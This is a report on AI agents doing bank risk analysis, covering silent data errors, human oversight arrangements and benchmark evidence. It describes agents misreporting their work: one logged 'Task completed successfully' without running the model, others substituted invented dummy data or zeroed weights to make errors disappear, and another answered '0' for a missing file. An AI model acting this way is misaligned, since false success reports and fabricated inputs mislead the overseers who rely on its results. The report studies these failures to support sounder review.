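# Reviewing AI agents that run risk analyses: agent errors, human oversight and misleading charts

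## How a risk analysis is made, and what changes when an agent runs it

Risk analysis means estimating how much an organisation could lose and how likely that loss is. A bank does this for borrowers who may not repay (credit risk), for prices that may move against it (market risk) and for fraud, outages and clerical errors (operational risk). An insurer does it for claims. Analysts have done this work for decades with databases, spreadsheets and statistical software, and banks have begun to give parts of it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that plans steps, uses tools such as databases and code, and acts on the results with little instruction between steps.

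Different people act on different products of a risk analysis. A loss estimate goes to the finance department, which sets money aside to cover the losses, so the estimate directly affects reported profit. At DBS, Singapore's largest bank, these allowances fell by a total of 41%, or $77 million, in the second quarter of 2026. DBS's *2Q26 media transcript* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the repayment of nearly $1 billion of weaker loans. A credit score goes to a loan officer, or to software that compares it with a cut-off. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) uses a synthetic scorecard with a cut-off of 550 points, on which an applicant already using 90% of the available credit scores 536 and is refused. A stress test recalculates losses under a bad scenario, such as a recession, and boards and supervisors use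 it to judge whether the bank holds enough capital. The most common written report in corporate lending is the credit memo, in which a banker asks colleagues to approve a loan. Relationship managers used to spend most of their effort on it, according to DBS's *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*.

### A loan book

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) lists three factors in the standard loss estimate: how likely a borrower is to default, how much of the debt the lender then loses, and how much the borrower owes.

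Expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually a year. A hypothetical lender has 10,000 loans of $20,000 each, $200 million in all. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses 45% of the amount owed, or $9,000 a loan. It sorts its borrowers into a safer segment A and a riskier segment B.

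| Segment | Loans | PD | Expected defaults | Loss per default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 2% | 160 | $9,000 | $1.44 million |
| B | 2,000 | 7% | 140 | $9,000 | $1.26 million |
| Total | 10,000 | 3% on average | 300 | $9,000 | $2.70 million |

Segment B has a fifth of the loans but nearly half of the expected loss. Each segment B loan misfiled under A lowers the estimate by $450. Setting the PD one percentage point too low lowers the estimate by $180,000 in segment B and by $720,000 in segment A, which is four times as large.

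The $2.7 million is an average over many possible years, and the loss in any one year can be quite different. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions. A crude stress test that doubles both PDs gives $5.4 million.

The multiplication is trivial, and all the difficulty is in the inputs. US bank regulators make a similar distinction. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and it excludes simple arithmetic. By that definition, a statistical method that produces the 7% is a model, but the table above is not.

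### The five stages

An analytic workflow leads from a question to a report or decision in five stages: definitions, data, calculation, interpretation and release.

**Definitions.** Somebody has to decide which loans count, over what period, and what a default is. If the request is vague, a human analyst can ask the person who made it. An agent can ask too, if its designers allow it, but it can also fill the gap itself and carry on. In *CredWise*, a prototype for credit decisions, Tiwari (2026) counts a loan as defaulted if the lender wrote it off and as sound if the borrower paid in full, and drops every loan with any other status. In a credit card task in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), who worked at the US card lender Discover, treated any payment 30 or more days late as a default. Both definitions are defensible, but they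 are not interchangeable. On Tiwari's definition, 19.7% of the loans from 2007 to 2016 defaulted, but that figure describes how loans ended, however long they ran, so it can't be used as a one-year PD in the loan book above.

**Data.** The analyst queries the loan system, joins tables, looks for odd values and may know a colleague who remembers that a field changed its meaning two years ago. An agent writes the query, runs it and reads the results much faster, but it can use only what somebody wrote down where it can find it. People also miss errors in data. Okpala and colleagues found applicants aged 1,000 in the prepared data of the most popular public solution to their credit card task. A subtler error is to use information that only becomes available after the loan decision. To avoid this, Tiwari removed the amount of each borrower's last payment from the inputs.

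**Calculation.** A bank's analyst usually runs code that others have already tested, and the same inputs always give the same answer. An agent may write new code for each run. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an agent can take different sequences of actions when given the same prompt, and that its result depends on the documents it retrieves and the tools it calls as well as on the language model.

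Designers differ a good deal in how much of the calculation they give to agents. In CredWise, a conventional statistical model produces the PD, and the agent layer routes each question to a component, choosing correctly in 43 of 45 test cases. A medical system in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) lets a language model propose rules for scoring patients' risk, while fixed statistical tests accept or reject each rule. Okpala and colleagues gave their agents the most freedom, letting them write and run the modelling code.

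**Interpretation.** The analyst explains the number, compares it with last quarter's and says how far to trust it. An agent drafts the same text, with tables and charts. An analyst who did the calculation remembers its problems, such as the 300 loans with no income recorded, but the agent that writes the report may have had no part in the calculation. In the crews that Okpala and colleagues built, a separate documentation agent compiles the results that other agents pass to it, so the report cannot include a doubt that none of them recorded.

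**Release.** A person signs the report and sends it to the committee, or posts the allowance to the accounts. An agent with the right access could also do this. Nagaraj and Lee define agentic systems by their capacity to take consequential actions, where older models only made predictions. *Recursive Governance* gives the examples of writing to databases, executing trades and sending messages to customers. Most credit systems that banks have described publicly stop before this step and hand a draft to a person.

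The largest change may be the loss of checks between stages. When several people share a workflow, each handover gives someone a chance to question a number. An agent can run from definitions to a finished draft without a pause, and a reviewer who sees only the draft misses those chances. A silent error, meaning a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no warning, can then pass from the first stage to the last.

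### Who checks the work

Banks had a system for checking quantitative work long before AI agents arrived. Its central idea is effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by competent, independent people with the standing to change how the bank uses it. The Federal Reserve asks for all three qualities together. Suppose the lending team set segment B's PD at 7%, and the team's bonuses grow with the volume of loans. A junior colleague on the team may spot that the true figure is 9% but keep quiet because the lower figure helps their bonus. An outside consultant has no stake in the bonuses, but may lack the standing to make the team correct the figure.

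Banks organise this into three lines of defence. The first is the developers, who build and run the model. The second is independent risk control, whose validators test the model and write findings. The third is internal audit. According to the Federal Reserve, it examines whether the bank's checking is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, and generally does not repeat the validators' tests. The guidance also warns against relying too much on the organisation chart, because the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is.

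This process does not suit agents well. A validator can ask a developer why the model leaves out loans under six months old. If an agent made that choice, the employee who started the run may not know about it. To answer the validator, the bank then needs a run record, the stored account of the agent's sources, code, intermediate tables and outputs. The 2026 guidance excludes agentic AI, so for now each bank decides how far to apply its existing practices.

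People can oversee an agent in several ways:

- Human approval of every output means that nothing the agent produces goes further until a person has accepted it.
- Human intervention on exceptions means that work moves on by itself unless a rule or an alert sends a case to a person.
- Human setting of limits means that people decide in advance what an agent may read, spend and do, and do not inspect each run.

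Real arrangements mix them. The Paypers' *b1BANK and Covecta deploy agentic AI across banking workflows* describes a US bank and its software supplier, whose agents produce referenced assessments for risk teams to review while staff spend more of their time on exceptions. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes adding limits to approval. A run may last at most 300 seconds, make at most 16 tool calls and cost at most five dollars, and the agent may propose findings but never approve anything. The design is mostly unimplemented, and the published code does not yet enforce the limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) finds that banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each use their own vocabulary to describe how reliable an agent is.

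### An early design: the Okpala crews

Okpala and colleagues published their system in February 2025. It used language models that are now several generations old (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1) and was tested on public datasets, with no customer data. It is still worth knowing in detail because it covers most of the workflow and the published logs record what the human did.

The design copies the structure of a bank. A modelling crew of eight agents builds a model. Its members fetch and split the data, explore it, prepare the variables, choose among candidate models, train the chosen one and measure it on loans held back for testing. A documentation agent writes up the work, and a judge agent reviews it. A model-risk crew of six agents then acts as independent risk control. One agent compares the documentation with a modelling guide, a second rebuilds the model to see whether the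 results repeat, a third examines which variables drive the predictions, and a fourth feeds the model distorted inputs. This crew has its own writer and judge.

A human expert runs both crews. The expert picks the next agent, adds instructions, reads the result, and either sends a correction or types "end". This comes close to human approval of every output. The judge agents also report to the expert. Finally, the authors checked the outputs themselves by running them side by side in their own programming environment. They estimate a 1–10% chance that an output misses expectations, but don't explain how they derived it.

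On a dataset of 32,581 loans, the crew's model reached 93.4% accuracy, against 92.9% for a standard automated tool and 93.7% for a strong public solution. These figures make all three look better than they are, because a model that predicted no defaults at all would have scored 78%. The ratios in the log are consistent with a test set of 6,517 loans with 1,445 defaults, of which the model caught 1,046 and missed 399. The paper's text at one point mistakenly assigns the code for default to the 78% majority of loans, when the ratios show that about 22% defaulted.

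The model-risk log is more instructive. The agent rebuilding the model crashed with an error message, the expert told it which software library to load, and the second attempt nearly matched the original results. In the stress test, the agent generated distorted loan data and logged "Task completed successfully", but it had never run the model on those data. The expert noticed that there were no results, read the code, found the missing step and sent the work back.

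The repeat run produced results, but one of them differs between the tool's output and the agent's final answer. It is an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. For one set of distorted inputs, the tool's output gives 0.766 and the agent's final answer gives 0.823, a value the output had listed for a different set. The expert typed "end". The judge agent praised the crew's proficiency, and the authors report that their own checks found the results consistent and accurate. Somebody could have introduced the mismatch while preparing the log for print, and the paper's discussion of the stress test relies on other measures. Still, the expert had noticed a missing result but apparently did not notice this wrong one, which looked plausible.

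This review had the expertise that effective challenge requires, but not the independence. The people who built the crews also checked them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo powered both the agent that trained the model and the agent that rebuilt it. An AI system had also written the modelling guide, for illustration. Ahmadi Achachlouei notes that the paper compares its modelling crew with other solutions, but never compares the model-risk crew with an ordinary validation workflow that uses fixed tests and no agents. The paper demonstrates that such crews can run from start to finish under close supervision, but it offers little evidence on how many faults they would find.

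Banks have since used agents for narrower jobs at a much larger scale. The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit* reports that on 19 August 2026 DBS announced a system for about 1,500 relationship and credit risk managers, after a pilot with 150. Its agents perform more than 70 tasks and combine annual reports, industry research and internal records into a first draft of a credit memo, which the bankers then refine. Asianet Newsable's *AI Could Slash Manual Banking Risk Tasks by Up to 70 Percent* cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could remove 60–70% of manual tasks in banks' risk functions, and a claim of "output quality" around 95% in early corporate lending projects. The article does not define output quality, so the 95% figure is hard to interpret.

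These figures seem to warrant some suspicion. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise skepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, because "AI adoption" has no clear definition and nobody has a good way to measure the return. DBS aims to cut the time its bankers spend on credit memos and related work by at least 30%. Finews.asia's report on the announcement, *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, gives no error rate for the drafts.

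## Errors in choosing, joining and calculating data

Running without an error message is only weak evidence that code is correct. A computer stops when it can't carry out an instruction, such as opening a file that doesn't exist. If an agent's code sums the wrong column, the computer runs it without stopping, and the result looks like any other number.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often this happens. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Some questions were about the gap between female and male unemployment, for example, and every question named the dataset to use. Necula ran each question three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 runs, with the model's extended thinking switched off. An answer counted as correct only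 if the program ran and the dataset, filters, layout, values and unit were all right.

| What the model received | Programs that ran | Correct answers | Wrong among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 71 of 90 | 25 | 65% |
| The question and a description of the dataset's codes | 69 of 90 | 46 | 33% |
| The same, with up to two retries guided by error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 | 23% |
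| The same, with up to two retries but no error messages | 87 of 90 | 69 | 21% |

Even in the best condition, one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

Agents commonly rerun their code after a crash, using the error message as a guide. In this test, the messages didn't improve accuracy: the model got 69 answers right both with and without them. Error messages can help explain a crash but can't show that a program looked up the wrong age group. The model used them to repair 20 crashed runs, all of which then ran to completion, but only 14 gave correct answers. The other six gave wrong answers with no visible sign of failure.

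Some of the measured error can come from the test itself. In an earlier version of the experiment, Necula had not told the model how to label rankings or units. The share of correct answers in the condition with error messages was 23.4 percentage points lower in that version, mostly because the scoring program rejected right answers in the wrong format. Benchmarks (sets of test tasks with known answers) often have strict format rules, so their failure rates should be read with some care.

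### An audit of silent errors

DS-STAR, a more elaborate agent, examines the files it receives and repeatedly checks its own plan. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep. It scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (69.8%), it delivered a wrong result that looked normal and did not report a failure.

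The audit sorts each silent error into one of five categories: wrong scope or selection, wrong transformation (which appears to include faulty joins), wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data. Silent errors made up 41.8% of the results DS-STAR delivered. Scope or selection errors made up 17.6% of delivered results (roughly 42% of the silent errors), and transformation errors made up 12.4% (roughly 30% of the silent errors). The other three categories account for the remaining 28% of silent errors.

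The 69.8% is the share of failed runs that had silent errors. Across all 1,054 tasks, the 405 silent errors amount to 38%. That rate doesn't carry over to a bank, because error rates depend heavily on the mix of tasks. On DABStep, which uses financial data, DS-STAR answered 86.1% of the easy tasks correctly but only 22.8% of the hard ones, which make up 84% of the benchmark. A bank that has an agent repeat the same monthly report should see fewer errors than one that keeps asking it new questions.

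A different model might also change the result, though perhaps not by much. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the DeepSeek model, DS-STAR's score on KramaBench rose only from 0.484 to 0.530. Yan and colleagues wrote mainly to present RADAR, a system that checks an agent's data operations as they run, so they had some interest in showing that existing agents fail silently.

### Wrong or missing sources

An agent can calculate everything correctly but use the wrong data. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which an agent had to select records by education requirement. Some of this information was in a dedicated column and some was in free-text job descriptions. The agent searched the column without considering the descriptions. It therefore analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, and all its later calculations were based on a biased sample.

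Lei and colleagues do not name the model behind this case. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and others, and newer models have since replaced them all. The newer models seem likely to make the same type of error, because nothing in the education column indicates that more records exist elsewhere. An agent faces the same problem when a lender keeps its renegotiated loans in a separate file.

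### Wrong filters

A filter selects the rows to include in an analysis, such as loans in segment B or defaults in 2025. Databases usually store such categories as short codes, and an agent that doesn't know the codes has to guess them. In Necula's test, the model chose wrong filters in 39 of 90 runs when it had only the question. This fell to 4 when it also had a description of the codes. Much of the problem was therefore missing information, which a bank can easily supply by giving the agent its data dictionary, which explains what each field and code means.

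A dictionary helps only while it is accurate. Suppose a system change recoded 600 of the 2,000 segment B loans in the hypothetical loan book as "B2". A filter for "B" now misses them. Each segment B loan contributes $630 to expected loss (7% of $9,000), so the estimate falls by $378,000, or 14%.

Yan and colleagues give the example of filtering for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", which returns no rows. A reader would probably notice an empty table, but if the agent adds the result to a larger total, the missing country contributes zero.

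### Rows lost or duplicated in a join

A join combines two tables by matching values in a column they share, such as a loan number. An inner join, a very common type, keeps only the rows with a match in the other table.

Suppose an agent adds collateral data to the hypothetical loan book by joining the loan table to a collateral table, which lists the cars, houses or deposits that borrowers have pledged. The join drops 1,000 of the segment B loans because they are unsecured and have no collateral record.

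| Illustrative figures | Before the join | After the join |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Amount owed | $200 million | $180 million |
| Average PD | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Expected loss | $2.70 million | $2.07 million |

Expected loss is now 23% too low, and no error message appears. Each figure in the last column is plausible by itself, and the lower PD could even be mistaken for an improvement. The join removed only a tenth of the loans, but they all came from the riskier segment, so expected loss fell by much more than a tenth. In practice the gap could be larger, because lenders usually recover less from unsecured loans and the 45% loss share would be too low for these borrowers.

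A left join, which can differ from the join used by a single word of code, would have kept all 10,000 loans and left the collateral column blank for 1,000 of them.

A join can also duplicate rows when one row has several matches. If 1,000 segment A loans have two collateral records each, say a car and a deposit, the join lists those loans twice and adds $180,000 to expected loss. Lost and duplicated rows can also offset each other in the row count. If both errors occur in the loan book, the joined table has 10,000 rows again, so a reviewer who compares only row counts would miss that expected loss is $2.25 million, which is still 17% too low.

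Agents have made both kinds of mistake in tests. Yan and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's inner join ran without an error but dropped a whole year of data. In another, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side and merged them without specifying which rows matched. The database therefore paired every row in one with every row in the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows.

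*Grain Theory* (2026) gives a formal account of how detailed each table is and explains why such duplication inflates totals. In its example, one table has sales by customer, channel and date, and another has sales by customer, product and date. If a customer bought three products through two channels on the same day, an agent that joins the tables on customer and date gets six rows for that customer, and a total of the channel sales counts each channel's sales figure three times. Database specialists call this a fan trap. Adding up each table to the same level of detail before joining them prevents it.

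A badly formatted file can make a join produce far too many rows. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of hourly space-weather measurements that had no column names. The software that read the files treated the first row of measurements as column names, and the merge that followed produced a table 260 times too long. This raised no error, but a simple check on the number of rows caught it.

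Duplicate rows in an early table cause errors in the tables that depend on it. Lei and colleagues give the example of a company whose account table lists the same account twice, both times marked as the most recent entry. The next table therefore doubles that account's spending from 10,000 to 20,000. The summary for executives then shows total spending of 35,000 instead of 25,000, and an average per account of 17,500 instead of 12,500. Their measurements suggest that inherited errors are common. When GPT-5 built a chain of tables from scratch, calculation errors inherited from an earlier table were about three times as frequent as new ones. A reviewer who finds a wrong total should therefore check several tables back before correcting the formula.

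Newer models are also less accurate on tasks that require joins. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 410 tasks, mostly about funds, shares and economic statistics. In each task, an agent received a question and a folder of files, typically 20, and had to return a complete table. All six models were less accurate on the 113 tasks that required a join, by 9.7 to 19.8 percentage points. Grok 4.5, the best model tested, scored 69.0% on tasks without a join and 59.3% on tasks with one. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 38.4% and 18.6%.

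Li and colleagues rightly call these comparisons descriptive rather than causal. When they traced Grok 4.5's failures to their source, only one came from a faulty join, set operation or removal of duplicates. Tasks with joins probably also tend to have more files, more conditions and more ways to misread the question.

### Wrong units and formulas

Large mistakes in units are easy to spot. If an agent reads balances in thousands of dollars as plain dollars, the loan book's expected loss comes out at $2,700, which is clearly too low. Small mistakes are more dangerous because the result can look reasonable. Suppose a stress scenario raises segment B's PD of 7% "by one percentage point", to 8%. This adds $180,000 to expected loss. An agent that reads it as an increase of one percent calculates a PD of 7.07% and adds only $12,600. Expected loss still rises, as it should in a stress test, so the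 error is easy to miss.

Necula attributed only 2 of the 90 results to wrong units when the model had just the question, but 6 or 7 in each of the other conditions. Each failure was assigned to the first component that was wrong, so many runs with wrong filters never reached the check on units. The model therefore probably didn't get worse at units. Fixing a common error can reveal another, which is a reason to keep testing after the first correction.

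Wrong formulas also often produce results of the right size and format. In another DAComp case, an agent had to calculate average unit prices for several sales channels. It calculated each channel's volume and revenue correctly, but then took a simple average of the prices instead of the required revenue-weighted one. The averages were wrong, and so were the conclusions about which channels were profitable. Again, Lei and colleagues do not name the model.

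The same mistake in the loan book would overstate the expected loss by 50%. The simple average of the two PDs, 2% and 7%, is 4.5%, which gives an expected loss of $4.05 million when applied to all 10,000 loans. The correct average is 3%, because segment A has four times as many loans as the other segment. Both 3% and 4.5% lie between the two PDs, so a reviewer doing a quick plausibility check would accept either.

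### Invented placeholder data

Programmers often test a program with made-up data before the real data are ready. Agents sometimes use made-up data when they can't find or read the real data, and then produce a result from the made-up data.

In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happened in an analysis of Higgs boson decays. Their main test used Gemini 2.5 Pro as both a supervisor that gave instructions and a coder that wrote the programs. They ran each of three steps 219 times and compared the outputs with reference solutions.

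| Step | Failures in 219 trials | Failures with dummy data | Share of failures | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 93 | 15 | 16% | 7% |
| Separating signal from background | 25 | 4 | 16% | 2% |
| Sorting events into categories | 57 | 4 | 7% | 2% |

The last two columns have different bases, so dummy data account for 16% of the failures in data preparation but appeared in only 7% of the trials. Neither percentage is a rate for current agents in ordinary use, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model and the task was specialised. The counts are also somewhat rough because the researchers used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to assign each failure to a single category.

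Other failures in the study were also silent. In 41 of the 93 runs that failed during data preparation, the agent set every data weight to zero, which removes the data from any weighted total. In 9 others, it used the wrong name for a variable in the physics files. The researchers attribute most of the problems at this step to a lack of context about how the files are organised, which fits Necula's finding that a description of the codes helps more than error messages do.

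The dummy data may have come from the way the system handled errors. It sent each error message back to the supervisor and allowed up to five corrections. An agent that still can't find the right file can make the error disappear by inventing numbers. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues could detect this because they already had the right answers, but a bank that runs a new analysis usually has nothing to compare it with.

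An agent can also turn missing data into a number without inventing a whole dataset. In a test from *TrustDABench* (2026), the model Qwen3.6-27B had to count the people who appeared on two lists, but the testers had removed the file containing one of the lists. The model detected that the file was missing, treated the list as empty, and answered "0". The right response was to refuse and name the missing file. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 detected two conflicting measurements for the same time, but checked only that all the values were numbers and that none were blank before continuing with its regression.

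In both tests the problem appears in the model's working notes, but the analysis continued. This is a practical reason to keep a run record, since searching it for words such as "missing", "duplicate" or "assume" could find doubts omitted from the final report.

If an agent can't find the PD for segment B of the loan book and uses segment A's 2% as a placeholder, expected loss comes out at $1.80 million, a third too low. The figure looks ordinary, so a reader of the report would have no reason to suspect that segment B's PD was a guess.

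### Failures of stronger models

The DataSpace audit gives the most detailed account of where a strong recent model goes wrong. Grok 4.5 answered 66.3% of the 410 tasks correctly. Li and colleagues looked in 136 of its failures for the earliest uncorrected mistake that determined the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the six models tested, proposed a cause for each failure, and a human researcher checked the evidence and confirmed or changed the proposed cause.

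| Where the failure began | Failures | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the output | 71 | Extra or missing columns (60), changed format or precision (9) |
| Understanding the request | 31 | Wrong idea of the output (17), wrong condition, period or population (13) |
| Interpreting the data | 12 | Wrong meaning of a field (5), conflicting sources (4), wrong unit, date or scale (2) |
| Reading the source | 9 | Records left out (5) |
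| Calculating | 5 | Filter logic (2), join (1) |
| Finishing the task | 5 | Running out of steps (4) |
| Choosing the source | 3 | Wrong file treated as authoritative (3) |

As with DS-STAR, these are shares of failures. The 71 output errors are 52% of the audited failures but 17% of all tasks, and many would do little harm in a bank. DataSpace marks a table as wrong if it has one extra column, which a credit committee might not notice. The 31 misunderstood requests matter more, because the table can look complete and still answer the wrong question.

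The low number of calculation errors is encouraging, but it conflicts with DAComp, which attributes about 59% of failures in its open-ended analysis tasks to execution and calculation, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Calculation accounts for 4% of Grok 4.5's failures on DataSpace. Improvements in the models probably explain part of this difference. But DAComp's category is broader, and its tasks end in a written analysis instead of a table, so we can't tell from this comparison how large that part is.

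The software around a model also affects its accuracy. Li and colleagues ran one model, MiMo-V2.5, in five agent programs, and its accuracy ranged from 31.0% to 46.3%. An error rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, software and task for which it was measured, and a bank that changes any of them has to measure it again.

Most of these tests use data that stay the same during the task, but banks rerun many analyses every night as new records come in. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests whether data pipelines that agents write still work when records arrive late, twice or out of order. In the loan book, if the record of a $5,000 repayment arrives twice, a borrower's balance could fall from $20,000 to $10,000 instead of the correct $15,000.

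Even strong models had trouble with this harder test. The pipelines were silently wrong in 16.7% of all test cases for Claude Opus 5, 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. The test deliberately creates conditions in which pipelines break, so a pipeline that handles tidy data would fail less often.

A one-paragraph warning about late, duplicate and out-of-order data reduced the observed rate to zero for both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the number of cases tested, the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%. The models could evidently write the correct code, but often did so only when warned about the problem.

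For Claude Sonnet 5, the warning turned most of the silent errors into crashes. Silent errors fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but total failures, including crashes, fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. This is still a useful improvement for a bank, because staff will notice in the morning that a pipeline crashed overnight.

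## Errors in definitions, statistical choices and written conclusions

An agent can use the right data, calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer because it measured the wrong thing. In the hypothetical loan book, the lender's policy treats a loan as in default once it is 90 days overdue, which gives the average PD of 3%. An agent that uses 60 days instead counts more defaults and calculates an average PD of 4.2%.

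| Illustrative figures | 90 days overdue | 60 days overdue |
|---|---|---|
| Average PD | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Expected defaults | 300 | 420 |
| Loss per default | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Expected loss | $2.70 million | $3.78 million |

Expected loss rises by 40%, although no borrower has become less likely to repay. The 60-day column is inconsistent because it uses a 45% loss share that the lender measured on loans 90 days overdue, and some borrowers who are 60 days late catch up again. If all 120 extra borrowers caught up and cost the lender nothing, the average loss per default would be about $6,430 and expected loss would still be $2.70 million. Either definition can give the right total if the PD and the loss share both use it. A reviewer who asks only whether 60 days is a reasonable definition would miss the inconsistency.

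### Vague requests

Requests often contain words that no column in the database defines. Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, tested how an agent handles such words. They wrote 250 requests about finance, human resources and public safety, and kept the 236 that the data could answer. The agent turned each request into a database query. It had descriptions of the columns, summary statistics and sample values, but no company policies or advice on how to analyse the data.

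The researchers then read each query and its result. They counted a failure when the query ran normally but answered a different question from the one asked. This happened 153 times, or in 65% of the requests.

| What the agent got wrong | Share of failures | Example of a request | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with what is normal | 28% | Unusually large withdrawals | Selected withdrawals above 10,000 |
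| Events over time | 26% | Recurring overdrafts | Selected every negative balance |
| Rules set by policy | 19% | Reportable transactions | Selected transactions above 50,000 |
| Meaning of a count or column | 14% | Most demanding jobs | Ranked jobs by how often they appeared |
| Rates and other derived figures | about 13% | Highest fatality rate | Ranked by total deaths |

The policy failures are a particular problem for banks because the data don't contain the right answer. A regulation or an internal manual sets out which transactions a bank must report. The agent had neither, so it made up a cut-off, sometimes based on how the data were distributed. An agent without the lender's default policy could arrive at 60 days in the same way.

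Some derived figures were wrong even though each part of the formula looked sensible. To find the total repayment on a loan, the agent multiplied the monthly payment by the number of months, then added the amount borrowed. The monthly payments already include the amount borrowed, so the formula counted it twice. For a $20,000 loan with 60 monthly payments of $400, the borrower would repay $24,000, but the agent's formula would give $44,000.

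The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably handle rates and repeated events better. It would still have to guess a bank's reporting threshold unless someone supplied it. The 65% depends on how many vague words the requests contained, and Mahmud and Kandogan both wrote the requests and judged the answers. They got similar results on requests written by other people, with failures in 19 of 31 financial requests and 88 of 130 difficult ones, but they judged those answers too. Some of the failures may be disagreements about convention. For example, they prefer to set the threshold for an unusually large withdrawal at two standard deviations above the average, which is common, but other rules are also reasonable.

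Written reports also leave out definitions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 72 published results on immigration and support for social policy. Both agents reproduced the results almost perfectly when they had the original code. When they had only a description of the methods, they got the direction and significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of the results, but matched the exact figures for about 1% or fewer.

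Much of the gap came from four choices that appeared in neither the published article nor its supplement. One was how to treat 999,996 in a survey's income column, where it meant that the person had not answered. Read as an amount, it gives everyone who skipped the question an income of almost a million. A validator who has an agent's report but not its code has the same problem with any choice the report omits.

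### Testing until something is significant

Other errors come from running too many analyses and reporting the best one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Analysts often call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%, so each test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of producing a false finding.

Suppose an agent tests whether 20 unrelated facts about borrowers, such as the weekday on which they applied, predict default. If none of them does and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is:

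1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The agent is therefore more likely than not to produce at least one false finding. If it reports only that weekday applications predict default, with a p-value of 3%, the result looks like a discovery. One correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests needs a p-value of 0.25% or lower. This brings the overall chance of a false finding back to about 5%, but a reader can make this correction only if the report gives the number of tests.

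Agents more often run 20 versions of one analysis than test 20 separate questions. They might drop the outliers, add a variable, or start the data a year later. These versions share most of their data, so the chance of a false finding is lower than the 64% for 20 separate questions. It's hard to calculate exactly, but it's usually still well above 5%.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). That p-value means little after such a search. Ten unrelated variables form 45 pairs, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one pair had a p-value of 0.019 or lower. The agent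 did disclose that it had searched all the pairs, which many human analysts don't do.

Scientists try to prevent selective reporting by preregistration, which means publishing an analysis plan before running the analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration does not work for research with language models. One likely reason is that a researcher can try a hundred versions of an analysis in an afternoon and then register the one that worked. The title proposes registering the plan for the next model, which nobody has been able to try yet.

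### How much human experts disagree

Careful analysts can reach different answers from the same data, even without selective reporting. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) measured this in finance in *Nonstandard Errors*. They gave 164 research teams the same 720 million trade records for a European share-index future from 2002 to 2018. Each team chose its own measures to test six hypotheses about market trends. The organisers guaranteed authorship to everyone who finished, so no team needed a striking result.

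One hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. Sampling error, which comes from having limited data, would typically produce a span of about 3.4 points. The analysts' choices added uncertainty that the standard error, the usual measure of precision, doesn't cover. One such choice was the time scale. Teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find falling efficiency, while some that compared days and months found it rising.

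The teams disagreed less on questions that required fewer choices, such as the clients' share of trading. Feedback also reduced disagreement. The teams received comments from other researchers, then saw the five best-rated papers, and finally could revise their estimates without supplying new code. The spread of their estimates fell by 47% over the whole process.

Most teams underestimated how much their estimates would differ, even though they were specialists. A bank's reviewer who sees only one analysis is likely to underestimate that difference too.

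### Many AI analysts, one dataset

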